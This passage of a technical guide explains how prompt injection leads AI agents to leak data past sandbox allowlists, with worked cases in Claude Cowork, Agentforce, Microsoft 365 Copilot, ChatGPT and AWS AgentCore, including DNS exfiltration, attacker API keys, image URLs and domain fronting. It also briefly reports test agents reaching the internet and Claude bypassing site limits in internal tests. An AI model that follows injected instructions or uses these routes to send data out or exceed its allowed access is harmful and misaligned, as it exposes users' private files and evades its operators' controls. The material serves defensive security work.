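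The steps about addresses guard against a different trick, called DNS rebinding. Whoever controls a domain's DNS records can answer the first lookup with a harmless public address and the next with an internal one. A filter that checks the first answer and then connects by name would reach the internal machine. For this reason, one sandbox's filter, whose source code is published on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, resolves each name once and checks the resulting addresses.

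Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to. It now refuses hostnames that resolve only to the computer itself or to link-local addresses, which include the usual address of cloud metadata services. It still permits other private addresses, because companies often want agents to reach internal servers. If traffic also passes through a company's own proxy, Claude Code skips this check because the company's proxy does the lookup.

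Docker's sandbox proxy skips its address check for hosts that the policy explicitly allows. This is convenient for internal services, but it relies on the owner of every allowed domain not to point its DNS records at an address the proxy would otherwise block.

Even the full procedure trusts the hostname in the request, and some traffic goes to a different destination from the one it states.

### Refusing by default

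The seventh step would have prevented the first flaw. If a filter refuses every request until it finds a matching entry, an empty list blocks everything without a special rule. The faulty library instead left the network open until it found a domain on the list.

Claude Code now follows the safer rule in some places but not in others. When a numeric address in an allowlist has two possible meanings, Claude Code uses the narrower one or drops the entry. When an ambiguous address is in a denylist, it blocks both meanings. But a denylist entry that it can't interpret blocks nothing, so a typo can leave a forbidden host reachable. Claude Code also breaks the rule by running commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start, unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting is on.

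Strict refusal blocks some legitimate connections. Developers often give a test site on their own computer a name such as `myapp.test`, and the new address check blocks it until they add the numeric address to the allowlist. Database clients that ignore the proxy fail regardless of what is on the allowlist. Developers can exempt a command from the sandbox to avoid these failures, but this removes the command's file limits as well as its network limits. If the exempt command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with the developer's full access. Anthropic suggests an approval prompt for each run of such a script, which helps only if the developer reads the script before approving.

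## Claude Cowork: files sent out through an approved domain

Both flaws in Claude Code's filter let traffic reach hosts that the developer had not approved. In Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, private files could leave through a domain that the filter correctly allowed, so better hostname matching would not have helped.

Cowork is a general-purpose agent that reads, edits and creates files on a user's computer, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026). Most of its users are not programmers, and Anthropic decided it couldn't expect them to judge shell commands. It wanted a boundary that always holds and requires no input from the user.

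Claude's code runs in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the real computer, programs in the VM can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's saved credentials stay in the real computer's keychain. A proxy checks outgoing traffic against an allowlist, which has to include `api.anthropic.com`, the address where programs send requests to Claude.

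At first the whole agent ran inside the VM. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out because Cowork was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the VM. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, so the VM's limits don't cover them.

### How the files left

Suppose the office worker from the salary job gives Cowork a folder that holds `salaries.csv` and a report template from an online forum. The attack that Anthropic describes would go like this:

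1. The template contains hidden instructions and an API key, a long password that tells Anthropic's servers which account a request belongs to. The key belongs to the attacker's account.
2. The worker asks for a report. Claude reads the template and follows the hidden instructions.
3. Claude reads `salaries.csv` and sends it to the Files API, Anthropic's service for storing files, using the attacker's key.
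4. The proxy finds `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist and forwards the request.
5. Anthropic's server stores the file in the attacker's account.

The VM still limited the damage, since Claude could read only the files in the folder. But the worker's employer would have had trouble noticing the theft. Anthropic points out that after such a leak the log contains only a successful, authorized API call. The VM also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

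### Two public reports

Johann Rehberger, who also showed the weakness of `azure.com` in Codex, found this route before Cowork existed. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he describes using it against the code execution feature in Claude's chat product. The feature's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first domain on its list was Anthropic's API. In his demonstration, a malicious document led Claude to save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it to another account through the Files API, which accepted up to 30 MB at a time.

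Rehberger reported the problem on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. He argued that it was a security flaw in the default network settings and published his findings within days. Anthropic then reversed its position, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Rehberger dates the reversal to October 30 and says Anthropic blamed a mistake in its process.

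The route was still open when Cowork launched in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it on January 14, two days after the launch. In the scenario, a user connected a folder of real estate documents and asked Cowork to analyze them with a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of work. Hidden text in the skill led Claude to upload a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but in a separate test the larger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records.

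Simon Willison summarized the attack the same day in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026), calling it "a creative workaround". He had already criticized Anthropic for advising Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, because he thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, and noted that Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to organize their desktops with it. The criticism is fair, given Anthropic's reason for building the VM.

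Anthropic acknowledged the risk within days and said it was updating the VM, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's later engineering account attributes the discovery to an unnamed third party, and its details match PromptArmor's report.

In that account, Anthropic says that defenses in the model could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch, but Rehberger's experience suggests otherwise. His attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time and found the visible API key especially suspicious. He had to disguise the request before it worked reliably. A stranger's credential inside a document is a warning sign, and the model sometimes noticed it. But an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until the model misses it, so Anthropic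 was right to put the fix outside the model.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Cowork needed `api.anthropic.com` on its allowlist to get answers from the model, but the same entry let it upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain.

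Cowork's users already trusted Anthropic with their files, and the danger came from another customer of the same service. Someone approving a domain should therefore ask more than the usual question of who owns it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests asking whether a user of the service can get an address there and monitor its traffic, whether the service accepts uploads made with a key that an attacker supplies, and whether an agent could submit content to a place on the service that an attacker controls. Answering the question about keys would have exposed the flaw in Cowork.

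An allowlist entry can also come to permit more than it did when someone approved it. If a domain's operator later adds file sharing, every agent with access to that domain may be able to share files, even though nobody has changed the allowlist. An administrator therefore has to review old entries as well as new ones.

### A proxy that checks the account

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding another proxy inside the VM for traffic to its API. The proxy decrypts each request, reads its credential, and re-encrypts it before sending it on. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle proxy, after the attack that works the same way.

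Each Cowork session has its own token, a temporary credential with narrower rights than the user's login. Anthropic can revoke it without affecting that login. The proxy forwards a request to the API only if the request carries this token, so it would reject an upload of `salaries.csv` that used the attacker's key. If the hidden instructions told Claude to use the session's token instead, the file could only go to the worker's own account, where the attacker can't read it.

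The proxy also blocks any header (a labeled field sent with a request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch something on the sender's behalf. The server would make that connection itself, so the VM's allowlist would not apply.

Anthropic would have difficulty rejecting the upload on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program that uses the API. The attacker's key is valid, and the Files API is meant to store files in the account that the key identifies. The sender's network address wouldn't be enough to identify the upload as an attack, since the worker might have a good reason to run another program on the same computer with a different key. Software inside the VM, however, can establish that the request came from a Cowork session and which token that session should use.

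The drawback of this position is that the proxy shares a machine with the code it restricts. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM operate outside the VM's operating system and would survive if the agent gained full control inside it. The proxy runs inside the VM, so it would probably not survive. The fix therefore relies on the VM's internal limits to stop hostile code from tampering with the check.

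Rehberger had recommended nearly the same rule in October, proposing that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. He also warned that other domains on the default list might permit similar leaks, which a check on Anthropic's own token would not prevent.

### Domains that strangers share

On many useful domains, anyone can publish material or open an account. PromptArmor gives several examples from the lists that companies commonly write:

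- **Code hosts.** An agent needs GitHub to download projects. An injected instruction could have it upload private data to a public repository, or fetch further instructions that the attacker has posted there.
- **Package registries.** An agent could publish private data on npm inside a new package that the attacker then downloads.
- **Online forms.** A company may allow `docs.google.com` for its own documents, but Google Forms uses the same domain. An attacker can create a form there and collect whatever the agent submits.
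- **Cloud storage.** As with machines under `azure.com`, a stranger's storage at Amazon or Microsoft can have an address with the same ending as the company's.

The storage problem often comes from a wildcard that someone wrote to save time. Suppose a provider gives each customer, or tenant, a subdomain of `storage.test`, and Acme has two accounts there. Acme's agent needs only the main account.

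| Requested host | Owner | Wildcard entry `*.storage.test` | Exact entry `acme.storage.test` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `acme.storage.test` | Acme | Permit | Permit |
| `acme-archive.storage.test` | Acme | Permit | Refuse |
| `stranger.storage.test` | Someone else | Permit | Refuse |

The exact entry prevents the agent from sending data to the stranger's account. It requires a little maintenance, because Acme must add the archive if the agent ever needs it. The entry is safe only while Acme controls the name, since someone else may be able to take over a name that Acme gives up, as can happen with expired domains.

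PromptArmor recommends exact hostnames over wildcards for this reason, but the advice works only if each customer has a separate hostname. On GitHub, the account's name is in the path, the part of a web address after the hostname. Anthropic's API identifies the account by its key, so different customers can send requests to the same address. A filter that checks only hostnames can't distinguish the customers of either service.

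### Narrower rules and their costs

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply narrower rules. Decrypting traffic also makes the proxy more sensitive, since it handles the contents of every request it opens, including passwords. Some programs stop working behind such a proxy because they accept only the real server's certificate.

A rule on paths, which Copilot's firewall also supports, could let an agent download from Acme's GitHub repositories and refuse requests for anyone else's. But someone has to find out which paths each tool uses and update the rule when the service changes them. Blocking one dangerous path is also less reliable than allowing a few safe ones. In Cowork, a rule blocking the Files API would have stopped the upload, but it might have left open the route Rehberger had considered first, which was to send stolen data to an attacker's account through the API's chat function.

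Restricting the HTTP method, as Codex can, works better for package registries, because it lets an agent install packages but not publish them. It would not have suited Cowork, because file uploads and ordinary requests to the model both use POST, so the rule would have blocked both. It also would not reliably protect a domain that hosts forms, since PromptArmor notes that an attacker can set up a Google form that accepts answers through a GET request. The rule also blocks harmless searches on services that require POST for them.

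Tying requests to an account, as Anthropic did, addresses the Cowork attack most directly. But services put credentials in different parts of a request, so each service needs its own rule. Anthropic's rule also blocks some legitimate work. If a Cowork user asks Claude to write a program that calls Anthropic's API with the user's separate developer key, the proxy will reject the request when Claude tests the program.

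On a service where accounts can publish, files can leak even if requests are tied to the user's account. An injected instruction could make the agent post `salaries.csv` in a public repository under the worker's GitHub account, and the attacker would not need a key. To prevent this, the worker could give the agent a token that can only read, or one that can write only to a particular private repository. The agent could not then do some jobs the worker might want, such as creating a new project.

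Operators can also keep credentials outside the sandbox, as Claude Code does when it masks them. Cloudflare, which runs sandboxes for other companies' agents, describes its version in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*. A program in the sandbox sends a request to GitHub without a token. A handler, a small program outside the sandbox, adds the token and forwards the request. The operator can replace a token in one place, and the next request will use the new one.

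Like Claude Code's masking proxy, the handler has to decrypt traffic, so Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox. If every sandbox shared one key, someone who stole it could impersonate websites to all of them.

Hiding a token does not prevent its misuse. If an injected instruction has the agent send a harmful request to GitHub, the handler will add the token to that request too. The handler must also deal with any credential already in the request. Cloudflare's sample code sets one named header and leaves the others unchanged. If a service accepts keys in more than one header, an attacker's key might therefore get through alongside the real one. A safer handler would remove every credential the sandboxed program supplies, or refuse the request, as Anthropic's proxy does. Someone has to write and maintain a handler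 for each service, and anyone who breaks into the handlers gets all the tokens.

Cloudflare also lets an operator change the rules while a sandbox is running. Its example allows GitHub and npm during installation, then blocks all web traffic. This is similar to the default in Codex and has the same drawback for jobs that need another download later.

Developers need to examine what each allowlist entry grants, even when there is only one. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through the one service their environment allowed. OpenAI has since removed internet access from the training of its frontier models, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).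 Developers who cut off internet access have to supply offline copies of any websites or packages that a model's tasks require.

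## Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot: links and images that carry data out

In Cowork, code running in the agent's sandbox sent the files out, so the upload had to pass through a proxy. An assistant that runs no code can still leak data, because the page that displays its answer also makes network requests. In 2025, researchers disclosed leaks of this kind in Salesforce's Agentforce, whose agents work with a company's customer records, and in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Both vendors allowed such requests only to trusted domains, but the researchers got data out through domains on each vendor's list.

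### How an answer makes a request

Chat assistants usually write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. An image is written as a web address, and the user's browser automatically fetches the picture from that address when the answer appears on screen.

Suppose the office worker asks an assistant to summarize an email from a stranger, and the assistant can also read `salaries.csv`. Hidden text in the email instructs the model to end its summary with an image whose address contains a colleague's name and salary. When the browser requests the image, it sends both to the attacker's server, and the worker may notice only a broken picture.

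The model made no tool call to send the data, so a hook that inspects tool calls has nothing to block. A proxy around the agent's sandbox doesn't help either, because the request comes from the worker's browser.

A link normally leaks data only if someone clicks it, but messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch the linked page to show a preview, which leaks the data without a click. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can message through such apps, was exposed to this leak by default on Telegram. Willison (2024) noted that developers who connect a chatbot to Slack can turn off previews for its messages.

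### The browser's own allowlist

A website can limit these requests with a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that the server sends with a page and the browser enforces. Each rule covers one type of content. A short policy might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' pictures.example.com; script-src 'self'
```

The first rule allows images only from the site itself and one other host, so if an answer contains an image from anywhere else, the browser never requests it. The second rule allows scripts only from the site itself.

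Websites use CSPs mainly against injected code, but CSPs also work against image leaks. Johann Rehberger reported such a leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft fixed it that May with a CSP, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. However, an image rule has no effect when a user clicks a link, and a CSP can't restrict requests from a server rather than the browser.

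### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain for $5

Noma Security's *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes an attack that starts with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that adds details from a public web form to a company's customer database. The name fields hold at most 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, enough for a long set of instructions. In Noma's test, an employee asked Agentforce to look at a new lead (a potential customer) and answer that person's questions. Agentforce followed the instructions in the description, collected the email addresses of the company's leads and put them in an image URL.

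Salesforce's CSP allowed images from 22 outside domains and wildcard patterns. One entry covered `my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5 and received the data there. The browser couldn't detect the change of owner, because a CSP identifies domains only by name.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and published it on September 25, rating its severity 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back the domain. It also began blocking addresses in its agents' output unless they were on a list called Trusted URLs, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The blocking started on September 8, before Noma published the flaw.

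Taking back the domain would not have been enough to stop the leak, because the same CSP allowed every subdomain of `amazonaws.com` and `cloudinary.com`. An attacker could probably have opened an account with one of those services and received the data there without buying a domain.

The second repair is much broader. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Agentforce's chat in the Salesforce web app replaces each untrusted address with `[URL_REDACTED]` before it displays an answer, including addresses inside HTML and styling code. The browser then has no address to request, and the user has no link to click. The replacement doesn't cover the agent's tool calls, which need separate checks.

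The drawback is that administrators have to add every outside site their agents legitimately link to, such as help pages and feedback forms. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, each entry applies across the company's whole Salesforce system, not only to its agents.

Administrators can also easily add addresses that allow too much. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses `https://docs.google.com` as its example of an address to trust, but trusting it also allows Google Forms created by strangers. Salesforce has separate permissions for images, scripts and other content, so administrators can reduce the risk by blocking images from a trusted address. PromptArmor recommends allowing images only where a company needs them.

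### EchoLeak: a trusted service that passed requests on

Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found a way to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the employee didn't have to click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in it. The attack got past three safeguards:

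1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Markdown has several ways to write them, and the filter missed some.
3. The page's CSP blocked images from unlisted domains, but a service on one of the listed domains would fetch any address it received.

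The first such service that Aim Labs found belonged to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. The attack through SharePoint worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams did not require this. The browser sent Teams a request that contained the attacker's address and the stolen data, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. The CSP allowed the browser's request and had no control over the one from Teams.

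A redirect also starts at a trusted domain and ends somewhere else, but the browser makes both requests and checks each against the CSP.

| Route to the attacker's server | What makes the final request | Result under the CSP |
|---|---|---|
| A listed site redirects the browser to an unlisted domain | The browser | Blocked |
| A listed site fetches the unlisted address itself | The listed site's server | Permitted |
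| The attacker buys a listed domain that has expired | The browser | Permitted |

According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. They and the official vulnerability record date the public disclosure to June 11, but Ravia's article is dated May 31. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

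Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored it at 7.5 (high). According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both scores reflect a serious loss of confidentiality, but Microsoft's is higher because it also counts effects beyond Copilot and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips outside content of images and of the type of link that the filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Keeping such messages away from internal documents is the more dependable protection, because it doesn't require a filter to recognize every form of attack. But it makes Copilot less useful to people who need answers drawn from both.

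Reddy and Gujral also suggest labeling outside text so that the model doesn't treat it as instructions. This defense is weaker because the model can still follow instructions in the labeled text.

**Copilot had the same weakness a year later.** In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack on Copilot's search page. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot. The browser requested an image in Copilot's answer while the answer was still arriving, but Microsoft's filter disabled the image only after Copilot had finished writing. The CSP allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address.

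Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and rated it critical, although its numerical score was 6.5, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The list Ravia published in 2025 already included `*.bing.com`. If Microsoft had checked every entry after EchoLeak for services that fetch outside addresses, it might well have found this one.

Data can also leak when an agent's output appears in another program. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could send data to an attacker when displayed. A filter that covers only the chat window would not block these images.

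### Maintaining the list

ForcedLeak was possible because someone let a domain expire while a security rule still relied on it. To prevent this, a company should assign each allowlist entry to a person who knows why it is there and checks that the expected organization still owns the domain. Registration records include an expiry date, so a script can warn that person months ahead. A company that wants to give up a domain should remove it from every allowlist before letting the registration lapse. It can't renew another company's domain, so it should disable the entry as soon as that domain expires.

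The entries can also have expiry dates. If each entry stops working after a year unless its owner renews it, forgotten entries eventually disappear. This will sometimes break a page that still needs the entry, but a broken page is easier to notice than a leak.

Unused entries are hard to identify by reading the list. Microsoft's list for Copilot had 43 entries when Ravia published it, and 14 were exact repeats, so it had probably gone some time without a careful review. Browsers have a report-only mode that reports violations of a CSP without blocking anything, and Microsoft recommends it for testing a new policy before enforcing it. A company could use this mode to test a shorter list for a few weeks, though the test might miss a feature that people use once a year.

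Salesforce's *CspTrustedSite* explains that some earlier API versions automatically gave image-loading permission to entries with no permissions selected. Old entries therefore need particular attention, because they may have image permissions that nobody chose. Salesforce also adds its own addresses to each customer's policy, and only Salesforce can maintain those.

Someone has to examine what each allowed domain does to find redirects and relays. Varonis advises looking for any service that fetches a user-supplied address. That is a lot of work for a wildcard such as `*.bing.com`, which covers a whole search engine. A better entry would name a single host that only stores images. Software that follows redirects itself, such as an agent's web-fetching tool, should check every new address before contacting it.

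### OpenAI's check on exact addresses

OpenAI takes a different approach to links that ChatGPT opens on its own. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which defeats a check of only the first domain. A strict list also produces many false alarms, and people learn to click through them.

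OpenAI instead asks whether the exact address was already public. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages and records their addresses, works without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically, OpenAI compares the full address with the crawler's index:

1. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it.
2. If it isn't, OpenAI either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

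If an injected instruction builds an address from a colleague's salary, that address is very unlikely to be in the index. This check would probably have stopped both ForcedLeak and EchoLeak, because the full addresses contained stolen data even though their domains were trusted. The check doesn't depend on who owns the domain or whether a service there forwards requests.

Many harmless addresses will fail the check, including new pages, private documents and links made for one person. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts an address the user types into the chat, which would avoid some of these false positives. For the rest, the user still has to decide whether to heed a warning. OpenAI says such cases are rare and that it can show the user exactly what information would be sent, which makes the decision easier.

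OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or a prompt injection, and the check doesn't cover data that an agent sends in the body of a request.

A small leak also remains because the choice of page can carry information. Rehberger explains that an attacker could assign one indexed page to each letter and digit, then have the agent visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Each choice among *N* pages conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 5.2 bits for 36 pages. A nine-digit Social Security number holds about 30 bits, so leaking it would take at least six visits with 36 pages, or at least three with 4,096.

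*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT in which the security company Radware used a separate web address for each character of data. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless they were in a public index or the user had supplied them. An attacker must now use pages already in the index, which is only a modest obstacle for someone with a large website.

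Rehberger suggests that OpenAI also stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or have it reuse a stored copy of the page. Either measure would make repeated letters harder to send, though an attacker could assign several pages to each letter. He also warns that the check works only where OpenAI's developers apply it. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

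Anthropic imposed a stricter limit on Claude's web-fetching tool after a researcher used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that the tool can no longer follow links in the pages it fetches. This blocks the attack, but it also stops Claude from using the tool to browse from one page to the next.

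## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Vercel Sandbox: traffic the domain filter did not stop

A sandboxed program can also send data out without requesting a web page or an image. Researchers found two ways to do this in services that run agents' code on cloud servers. In Code Interpreter, part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a program could send data out inside DNS lookups. In Vercel Sandbox, a program could send an approved server a certificate that made the server contact an attacker's machine.

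### AgentCore's three network modes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AgentCore, a set of services for running AI agents. One of them, Code Interpreter, uses small virtual machines to run the Python, JavaScript or shell commands that an agent writes. If the office worker's employer had built an assistant on AgentCore, the model would write `average.py` and Code Interpreter would run it. Pandas is preinstalled, so the job would not need a package registry.

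The customer chooses one of three network modes:

- Public mode gives the code full internet access.
- Sandbox mode gives it access only to S3, AWS's file storage service.
- VPC mode connects it to the customer's virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS where the customer sets the rules. AWS added this mode in September 2025, as it announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025).

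AWS originally advertised sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", according to the security company BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). BeyondTrust found that the mode blocked ordinary connections but let DNS lookups through.

### How a lookup carries data

Before a program connects to `www.shop.test`, it sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds DNS answers for other machines. If the resolver has no stored answer, it sends a query to the `shop.test` name server, which the domain's owner controls, so the owner can see the full name the program looked up.

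Code in sandbox mode needed DNS to find S3's network address, but the resolver also accepted queries for every other domain. A hostile script could encode a password as the first part of a hostname under the attacker's domain and then look up that hostname. The sandbox would block any connection to the address that came back, but by then the attacker's name server would have received the password. In BeyondTrust's first test, the command appeared to fail, but the lookup reached the researchers' server.

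An attacker who runs a name server chooses the addresses in its replies, so they could also send instructions into the sandbox by encoding them in those addresses. BeyondTrust used lookups and replies together to run commands inside the sandbox and read the results.

An attacker first needed to get hostile code into Code Interpreter. BeyondTrust did this with a spreadsheet containing a prompt injection, so a cell in `salaries.csv` could have done the same.

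### Why a few bytes are enough

BeyondTrust's demonstration put up to 60 characters of encoded data in one label of each hostname, just under the DNS limit of 63. The encoding uses 64 different characters, so each one carries 6 bits:

60 × 6 = 360 bits = 45 bytes

Ordinary English text takes one byte per character. A secret of *n* characters therefore needs *n*/45 lookups, rounded up.

| Data | Size | Lookups |
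|---|---|---|
| A 16-character password | 16 bytes | 1 |
| An AWS secret key | 40 bytes | 1 |
| A short SSH private key file | About 400 bytes | 9 |
| A salary file with 10,000 rows of 50 bytes | 500,000 bytes | 11,112 |

At 20 lookups a second, sending the whole salary file would take a little over nine minutes. Monitoring software might notice thousands of strange lookups, but a password can be sent in one. Slowing the channel down would therefore protect large files much better than it would protect credentials.

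How much data could be stolen also depended on what the code had permission to read. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every S3 file and every secret in the customer's Secrets Manager, AWS's service for storing credentials. The salary script needs one file, and a role limited to that file would have exposed far less data, though it would not have closed the DNS channel.

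### AWS first changed the documentation

BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but soon withdrew it because of unspecified "other factors". On December 23 it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card.

BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026. AWS said that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups to support S3. It changed the documentation to describe "limited external network access" instead of none, and recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation.

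That explanation justified letting code look up S3's hostname, but not the hostnames of unrelated third parties. The new wording also helped only customers who reread the documentation. AWS fixed the problem on April 15, a month after the disclosure, and BeyondTrust reports that data can no longer leave sandbox mode through DNS.

An independent test supports this. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same script in all three modes on April 26. In sandbox mode, DNS lookups for Google and GitHub failed. The names of four AWS services still resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection.

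### The recommended mode had the same gap

Gebala expected VPC mode to be the most isolated. He set up a private network with no route to the internet, and connections to outside sites timed out. But DNS lookups of outside domains still succeeded, because AWS's standard resolver for private networks will look up any domain. He showed that this path was open but did not steal data through it, since he had not set up a name server to receive the data.

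He then added Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS product that filters DNS lookups, and allowed only names under `amazonaws.com`. Lookups of outside names failed, while those for AWS's own services still resolved. AWS was therefore right that VPC mode gives customers control over DNS, but customers have to configure it themselves. The basic filter costs $0.60 per million lookups.

An automated audit could easily miss this. AWS offers a compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that flags any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode. It checks only the mode, so it would approve the VPC configuration in which Gebala found the open path. He also found that AWS's built-in interpreter doesn't appear in the list that audit scripts retrieve, so an administrator has to check for its use separately.

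Data can still leave sandbox mode by another route, Amazon S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* describes how code in this mode can read and write other AWS customers' storage, even without an AWS role of its own. A hostile script could therefore upload `salaries.csv` to an attacker's storage. Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents the access to S3 and can't know which storage each customer needs.

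Allowlisting a cloud storage domain creates the same weakness, and a DNS filter that permits S3 doesn't address it. Sonrai Security recommends VPC mode with a gateway endpoint, a controlled route to S3 whose policy can specify which storage is permitted. The customer then has to update the policy when a job needs files from other storage.

### Vercel reads the hostname that a program states

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, sells sandboxes for running untrusted code. Each sandbox has full internet access by default, but a customer can block all traffic, including DNS, or write an allowlist. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that the firewall enforcing these settings runs outside the virtual machine, where the code inside can't change it. The firewall intercepts connections and DNS lookups automatically, so programs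 don't need to be configured to use a proxy.

Suppose the allowlist contains `pypi.org`. A connection to the registry goes through these steps:

1. The program looks up `pypi.org`. The firewall permits the lookup because the domain is on the list.
2. The program opens a connection and starts the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption. Its first message states the hostname it wants.
3. The firewall compares that hostname with the allowlist and checks that the network address isn't in a forbidden range.
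4. If both checks pass, the firewall forwards the connection without decrypting it.

The hostname travels unencrypted in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). A single network address can serve thousands of websites, each with its own certificate, so the server needs the hostname before it can send the right certificate.

Vercel chose to read the SNI because IP address rules can't distinguish websites that share an address. A conventional web proxy can, but it breaks programs that don't use web protocols, such as Redis and Postgres database clients. Reading the SNI works for most encrypted traffic, whatever the program sends afterward.

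According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a policy that allows a range of addresses but no domains leaves DNS unrestricted. Code can then send data out in DNS lookups, as it could in AgentCore, even if the allowed range covers only a private network. Vercel recommends using domain rules or blocking all traffic to restrict DNS.

### Domain fronting

A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname in the SNI, but the program it is restricting writes that hostname. The web request inside the encrypted connection contains a second hostname, in the Host header. The two normally match, and only a machine that can decrypt the connection can detect when they don't.

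Domain fronting uses this mismatch. Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that serves many customers' pages from the same machines. Suppose an allowlisted site, `manual.test`, and an attacker's site, `stranger.test`, use the same CDN.

| Hostname field | Readable by the firewall? | Normal request | Fronted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNI, before encryption starts | Yes | `manual.test` | `manual.test` |
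| Host header, inside the encryption | No | `manual.test` | `stranger.test` |

The firewall treats both requests alike. If the CDN uses the Host header to choose the site, it delivers the second request to the attacker's site. The firewall's comparison is correct here, unlike in Claude Code's null-byte flaw, where the filter misread a malformed hostname.

The technique works only if the two sites share infrastructure that accepts mismatched names. Vercel says many providers reject such requests, but its firewall does not prevent them by default. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's built-in proxy.

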